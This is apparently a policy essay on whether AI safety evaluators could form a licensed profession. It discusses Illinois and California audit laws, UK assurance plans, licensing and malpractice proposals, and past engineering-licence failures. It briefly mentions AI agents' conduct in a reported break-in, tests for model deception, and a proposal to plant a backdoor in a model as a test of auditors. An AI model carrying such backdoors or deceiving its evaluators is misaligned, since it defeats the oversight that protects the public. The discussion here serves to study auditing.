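Tiers would let a new evaluator start with easier work and build a record, so the scheme could be more open than a single demanding licence. But the highest tier would need expensive security and staff whom developers trusted with their secrets, which few organisations could provide. As with company audits, a handful of firms might end up with the most important work, and the auditor of auditors would have to recruit its inspectors from those firms. A single low standard would admit more competitors but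 give the public less reason to believe any of them.

### The settlement now forming

The law is moving towards a division of labour among the claimants. Accountants and assurance firms have the stronger position in checking whether a company follows its rules, since California accepts their existing standards. Technical evaluators are the obvious people to test models, but no state reserves that work for them. Illinois requires expertise from both but doesn't settle which will be in charge.

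The non-profit evaluators seem to be ahead in public opinion. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, investigated what the agents had done, and METR later investigated Anthropic's incidents. This evidence comes from press coverage, not surveys, and most people have probably never heard of METR. The evaluators' reputation also depends partly on the developers, who decide which evaluators get inside access and therefore which have something new to report.

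Outside evaluators hold what Abbott called an advisory jurisdiction inside AI laboratories. They can advise, but the company's own staff decide how to train a model, and its managers decide whether to release it. AIDS activists gained influence from an advisory role because researchers needed the patients the activists represented. AI developers need evaluators mainly for credibility, which they could also get from a more accommodating firm.

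From 2028, Illinois will require AI developers to hire auditors. These auditors will have a right to documents that embedded evaluators cannot now demand, but the law gives them no power to stop a release. A developer that dislikes one auditor's report can also hire a different auditor the following year.

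## Could an AI safety profession make its stewardship permanent?

Six things would have to happen before AI evaluators could become permanent stewards. They would have to agree on methods and set up accredited training in them. A law would have to reserve some of the work for people with that training, and another would have to require developers to buy that work. The evaluators would then need seats on the body that oversees them and authority over the release of AI systems.

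| Step | Position in late 2026 | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed methods | Partial: some common tests, no settled standard | Rival methods, or models that change faster than standards |
| Accredited training | Proposed in the United Kingdom | Employers who hire people without it |
| A reserved act | Partial: California will require registration from 2029, with no examination | A register that stays open to everyone |
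| Compulsory demand | Enacted in Illinois, starting in 2028 | Repeal, or a federal law that takes its place |
| Members on the oversight body | Absent: experts will only advise California's agency | A majority of outsiders |
| Authority over release | Absent | Developers' ownership of their models, or a government that keeps the decision |

Britain has a plan for the first two steps. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) promised to support a profession of AI assurance. Assurance means checking whether AI systems are trustworthy and work as intended. The government counted 524 assurance companies with about 12,500 workers, far more than the few hundred people who work on the dangers of the most advanced models, because assurance covers AI systems of every kind. It considered certifying assurance methods but decided that the market was not ready, since a certificate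 might imply a consensus that does not exist. It also thought it might be premature to set up a regulated industry body.

In June 2026 the government launched a consortium, led by BCS, the chartered institute for IT, to lay the groundwork for an AI assurance profession. According to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, the consortium will write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, consider a professional register, and recommend a route to formal recognition. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* reports an initial term of one year and lists the members, mostly standards bodies and professional institutes. techUK, the technology companies' trade association, leads an industry advisory group, according to its *DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step*. This group gives the companies that buy audits an early say in what their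 auditors should know. The consortium is closer to Larson's second model, in which the state starts the professional project, than to a campaign by practitioners.

The steps need not happen in order. Illinois has made audits compulsory before anyone has defined who is qualified to do them. Whoever wins the first contracts in 2028 will gain the kind of experience that later rules are likely to require.

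### Judging safety and deciding about release

A group can have a monopoly on judging safety without any power to decide whether a model is released. Suppose a law lets only licensed evaluators certify AI models as safe. A developer whose model fails can still release it, though it may have to explain the failure to customers and courts. Now suppose the law also forbids release without a certificate. The evaluators can then stop a release, and they can influence how the developer builds the model by saying what would change their minds.

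Even this veto is weak if evaluators compete. If 40 licensed firms can sign, a developer needs only one that is willing. The profession could make the veto effective by adopting a common standard and expelling members who sign too easily. A legislature would have good reason to want this, because a certificate that any developer can buy doesn't protect the public. But the few people who wrote and enforced the standard would then control every release.

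A legislature can avoid this by giving the decision to someone other than the evaluators. The FDA's advisory committees assess the evidence on a new drug, and officials decide whether to approve it. This division suits AI. Evaluators may be the best people to estimate the chance that a model would help someone make a biological weapon, but they have no special knowledge of how much risk the public should accept in exchange for, say, faster medical research.

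An official who cannot assess the evidence will often follow her advisers, because she will be blamed if she approves a model against their advice and it does damage, while few people will notice if she follows their advice and the public loses a useful product. An advisory monopoly can therefore become close to a veto without any change in the law.

### The case for closing entry

The law professor Chinmayi Sharma has made a detailed case for restricting who may work on AI. Her *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025) opens with the COVID-19 pandemic, when researchers and companies built hundreds of AI tools to diagnose patients or predict how ill they would become. Reviewers examined 62 of them and found none fit for clinical use, yet hospitals were already using some. Sharma blames engineers who either did not know how to build better systems or worked for companies that told them not to.

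The licence Sharma proposes would apply to people who build commercial AI products, not specifically to those who check them. A federal board would test applicants, write binding technical and ethical standards, and suspend or expel engineers who broke them. People harmed by careless work could sue the engineer for malpractice. Academic researchers and open-source contributors would not need a licence. Sharma would let the board decide whether AI engineering includes testing models, so the board could extend the licence to evaluators without a new statute.

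Sharma's main argument in *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023) is that a licence would protect engineers from their employers. Suppose a manager tells an engineer to skip a safety check to launch a product on Friday. At present, if she refuses, he can give the job to someone else. If a binding standard required the check, her replacement would risk his licence too, and the company would risk a lawsuit. Sharma compares this to a hospital, which can cut its budget but cannot make its doctors commit malpractice. Freidson hoped professions would have this protection, which AI evaluators lack.

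The protection depends on the quality of the standard. A standard that clearly requires the check helps the engineer, but managers and engineers will often disagree about new problems that the standard doesn't cover. Developers also employ many of the people who know enough to write the standard.

Sharma prefers licensing people because she thinks licensing companies or products would entrench the largest developers. A licensed engineer could leave, start a rival company and show investors her credentials. That is an advantage, but the engineer would still need enormous computing power to compete at the frontier, and Sharma accepts that only a handful of companies have the resources to build advanced AI.

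She does not defend every licence, and notes that American cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. She identifies three ways a profession can protect itself at the public's expense: it can lower its standards, fail to enforce them, or keep people out unnecessarily. Her safeguards address all three.

Sharma wants Congress to keep technical rules out of statutes so that standards don't fall. She thinks doctors made the mistake of letting state legislatures write medical standards into law, where they soon went out of date. To improve enforcement, she wants a well-funded board, open disciplinary proceedings, lay members with an interest in strict enforcement, and possibly a separate agency, such as the FTC, to discipline engineers. To prevent unnecessary barriers, she proposes a board with equal numbers of practising and non-practising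 engineers, active government supervision and competition law.

The accountants' experience with the PCAOB supports separate discipline. Balancing practising and non-practising engineers is a weaker protection, because engineers who have left practice may share their former colleagues' outlook or plan to return. Competition law is the least reliable safeguard for the federal board Sharma prefers. The dental board ruling she cites concerned state boards. In 2004 the Supreme Court held that the antitrust laws did not apply to the Postal Service because it was part of the federal government, and a federal licensing board would probably be exempt too. Congress would therefore have to put the safeguards into the board's own statute.

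### Does the field know enough to set binding standards?

Bryan Choi, another law professor, is more doubtful about treating AI developers as professionals. In an ordinary negligence case, a jury decides whether the defendant took reasonable care, but in a malpractice case it decides only whether she followed her profession's customary practice. In the words of a review of Choi's work on Jotwell, a site for discussing legal research, "the profession sets the bar". This gives a profession some control over its members' liability even if it has no say over which products reach the public.

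Choi (2024) argued in *AI Malpractice* that courts should defer to a profession in this way only when its work requires judgment because the science is uncertain, bad outcomes are unavoidable even for careful practitioners, and society depends on the service. He thought the first condition was partly true of AI. Much of the work is routine, but developers choose some important settings by trial and error, guided more by "folk wisdom" than by scientific understanding. The second is plainly true. He thought the third was not yet true, and compared AI to flying in the 1930s, when the law made operators pay for crash damage however careful they had been. He recommended the same strict liability for AI for the time being.

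Choi also asks why society should trust an occupation to govern itself when many of its leading members say that self-government cannot work.

Sharma replies that the lack of agreed standards is a reason to create a profession, because licensing would force the field to mature. Medicine is a mixed precedent, because American doctors agreed on a body of knowledge before anyone knew whether it worked. A new AI board under pressure to publish standards would probably copy the current practices of the largest developers, because they have the most experience. An engineer could then lose her licence for departing from them, even if her method was better. A few minimum rules, such as keeping records of training data and tests, would carry less risk. Sharma also expects professional standards to start with crude minimum requirements.

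A profession does not necessarily become more justified as its methods settle. Choi expects expert knowledge of deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, to become more uniform than knowledge of conventional software. If experts can agree on basic standards, an ordinary jury can apply them and courts need not defer to a profession. Abbott similarly argues that an occupation has trouble keeping work that requires too little inference. An AI safety profession might therefore have its best chance of establishing itself while experts still disagree, when the evidence for any binding standard is weakest.

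Choi and Sharma also disagree about whether malpractice liability requires a licence. *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI* (Tobey, 2018) reports that American courts have almost always refused to treat software developers as professionals, and that most of those courts cited the lack of uniform training, industry standards and state licensing. Sharma concludes that licensing has to come before malpractice liability. Choi answers that courts created malpractice law when medical and legal education were still undeveloped, so credentials were never essential. Tobey's cases are better evidence of what courts will do, but Choi's history shows that courts could decide differently.

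Strict liability would give developers a reason to pay for good evaluation without giving any occupation a monopoly on it. But a company cannot pay damages greater than its worth, so it has less reason to prevent the worst accidents than the public would like. Choi's view that society does not yet depend on AI dates from 2024, and he expects courts to move away from strict liability as AI becomes an ordinary part of life.

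### The licence that few software engineers wanted

In June 1998 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers began licensing software engineers. Texas had reserved the professional title of engineer for licence holders since 1937. Applicants with at least 12 or 16 years' experience, depending on their degree, could skip the examinations if they passed a stricter review and had enough endorsements from licensed engineers. By May 2002, only 44 people held a current Texas licence with software as their specialty.

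The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a major computing society, opposed the licence. In 1999 it called licensing premature, and in 2000 it left a joint committee on the software profession because it thought the committee had become too closely tied to licensing. It objected that the standard route to an engineering licence tested subjects such as fluid mechanics, which most software engineers do not need. It also feared that the public would treat a licence as a guarantee that the holder could produce reliable software, though nobody knew enough to guarantee that. A licensed AI evaluator's signature could mislead people in the same way.

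According to Friedman, most occupations that could get licensing want it. Software engineers had less to gain because they were already in demand and mostly worked for companies that could judge their skills. Some opponents also had something to lose. In *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, two professors worried that a strict rule would stop leading researchers from advising companies. Four years after the Texas decision, they reported "practically no effect" from licensing. No student had asked them about it, although Rice had renamed its software engineering course "software construction". The professors had opposed licensing from the start, but the small number of licences supports their account.

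A national licensing examination for software engineers also failed. According to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018), NSPE, the engineers' national society, developed it with the Texas board and two computing and electrical engineering bodies. NCEES, the council that runs engineering examinations, first offered it in 2013 and dropped it after April 2019. Only 81 people had taken it in five sittings. IEEE-USA, which had helped to develop it, blamed the general engineering examination that candidates had to pass first, which many competent software engineers were not prepared for.

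Companies could still hire anyone to write software, and few cared about the licence. Sharma's proposal would avoid this problem by making it illegal to build commercial AI without a licence. But the legislature would have to impose that requirement on a field whose main society has resisted licensing before, and whose employers would also resist. AI auditors are in a stronger position than either group of engineers, because Illinois will require large developers to buy their audits whether or not the developers value them.

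### How AI safety differs from older professions

AI safety specialists mostly work for a few developers or depend on them for access. This dependence weakens their position, as it weakened the engineers'. Their small number helps, because a small group can more easily agree on who belongs and what counts as good practice. But their employers compete with each other and forbid them to share much of what they know.

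Secrecy makes closure easier, even without a licence. ACT UP's members could read scientific papers and the plans for drug trials, but someone who doubts an evaluator's report on an unreleased model usually cannot see the model or the full results. According to the UK government, companies withhold information from auditors for reasons including commercial confidentiality and the fear that sharing too much would make their systems less secure. Evaluators with access have an advantage that outsiders cannot match by studying, but they lose it if the developer stops inviting them.

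Sharma thinks professional duties could force companies to share more. The American Medical Association condemns doctors who withhold new techniques for personal gain, and American law limits the enforcement of patents on surgical procedures against doctors. The comparison works well for methods of making AI safer, but less well for a detailed account of how to defeat a model's safeguards, which could help an attacker.

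Methods in AI safety can change within months, whereas professional standards take years to write. Sharma's model is the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, American psychiatry's guide to diagnosis, which thousands of experts worked on for six years. An AI safety manual that took six years would mostly describe tests for AI models no longer in use. Such rapid change makes it harder to control entry through examinations, because a course could be out of date before its first students finished. It also helps newcomers by reducing the value of long experience. But when no textbook is current, people learn the latest methods from colleagues, so connections matter more than study.

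AI may also do much of the evaluating. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (Lovén 2026) argues that licences certify human judgment, which AI can now imitate cheaply, while the law still requires a licensed person to sign. If a state let only members of a profession audit AI, they could keep charging for signatures after software had taken over most of the work. Lovén suggests certifying a specific way of working with AI, as pilots must qualify for particular types of aircraft, or making the person who signs strictly liable for the result. Personal liability would give the signer a strong reason to check the software's output, though she could never pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

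The people whom AI safety work protects are mostly not the evaluators' clients. This strengthens the case for licensing the profession, as Friedman's neighbourhood effects suggest, but it also weakens the checks on the profession once it is licensed. A patient can leave a bad doctor or sue him, but people endangered by a bad AI evaluation did not hire the evaluator and may never learn of the mistake. Sharma points out that bridges raise the same problem, since a city pays the engineer and its citizens suffer if the bridge falls. Civil engineers and company auditors are therefore better models for AI safety than doctors.

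### Why developers are likelier stewards

Secrecy and evaluators' dependence on a few employers both favour the companies. A developer already decides what to train and release because it owns the models and owns or rents the computers they run on. In Murphy's terms, property is a principal form of closure and a credential is usually a derivative one. Evaluators could take over stewardship only if a government took some of the owners' rights and gave them to the evaluators instead of keeping them.

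Large developers might welcome a small, closed profession if they could influence it. Audits would cost them a tiny share of their revenue and smaller competitors a much larger share, although Illinois exempts the smallest companies. Developers would keep control of their models, and a respected profession would vouch for them. Accountants were in a similar position before Enron. Developer influence over the profession seems a more likely danger than evaluators dictating to developers, because it requires no transfer of power.

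A government is the other likely steward. If officials believed a model could cause a disaster, they would probably want to decide themselves whether it could be released.

An AI safety profession would be more dangerous if governments could not manage without its members. Professional monopolies have lasted only as long as legislatures or courts allowed them, and an evaluators' veto could normally be ended the same way. But when Congress considered closing the PCAOB, the SEC's chairman wanted to move the board's staff to the SEC to do the work. If only a few hundred people understood the most advanced models, a legislature that abolished their board might have to hire them all back. Repeal would not end their control, because it would rest on scarce knowledge. Training people who do not work for the profession or the developers would therefore protect the public better than any wording in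 the statute.

Capable AI systems might make governments less dependent on expert evaluators. A minister could ask one to look for errors in an evaluator's report, but she would then have to trust the system, which one of the developers under evaluation might have built.

### Which safeguards would work

American courts favour state supervision as the remedy for boards controlled by practitioners. It would do little for AI if the supervisor could not understand the tests and approved whatever the evaluators proposed. Governments need their own technical staff, as the United Kingdom has at its AI Security Institute, and have to pay them enough that they do not all leave for the developers.

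Lay members are most useful on questions that need no technical knowledge, such as who should pay evaluators, which harms they should look for and how much risk is acceptable. The public is divided on such questions, and experts have no special authority to settle them. Sharma cites an online consultation in which 56 per cent of participants thought AI should prioritise marginalised communities, 25 per cent disagreed and 18 per cent were unsure. Lay members are less useful for deciding whether a test for deception works, and those who learn enough to decide may come to think like the experts, as some AIDS activists did. Short fixed terms would make this less likely, but members would leave just as they became well informed.

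Competition between auditors would protect the public better if a public body chose them and sent the developer the bill. That body could also have two teams test the same model without seeing each other's results. If one team reported a serious fault and the other found nothing, officials would know to investigate, even if they could not tell which team was right. This would be expensive, and few teams are qualified to do the work.

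Outside inspectors could test auditors as well as read their files. Suppose a public laboratory trains a model to insert a security hole into any program that mentions a particular bank. It gives the model to five audit teams, and only one finds the fault. A legislator could see which team did best without understanding the teams' methods. Such tests would partly solve the problem that good and bad evaluators can have identical records for years. They would also let self-taught newcomers prove their skill on a test that established evaluators had not written. But teams might learn to look only for the kinds of fault that the laboratory usually plants, so success would be weaker evidence that they could find dangers nobody has imagined.

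If evaluators published their methods, outsiders could learn the work and criticise it. Evaluators have good reasons to keep some tests secret for a while, because developers could train models to pass them, and some biological or cybersecurity tests could help attackers. They could publish a test after replacing it, unless it remained dangerous. They have less reason to hide what a developer prevented them from examining.

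Expiry dates can work even if outsiders do not understand the profession's work. Opponents of an ordinary statute need a majority to repeal it, but if a statute lapses after five years, its supporters need a new majority to keep it. Legislatures could also make individual licences expire, and require established evaluators to pass the same current test as newcomers. That would remove the advantage that doctors and other professions gained from grandfather clauses.

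The drawback of an expiry date is that developers could lobby to let useful oversight lapse. Legislators could reduce this risk by letting only the profession's exclusive right to do audits expire, while keeping the requirement that developers be audited. If legislators failed to agree on a renewal, new auditors could compete for the work, but developers would still have to hire an auditor.
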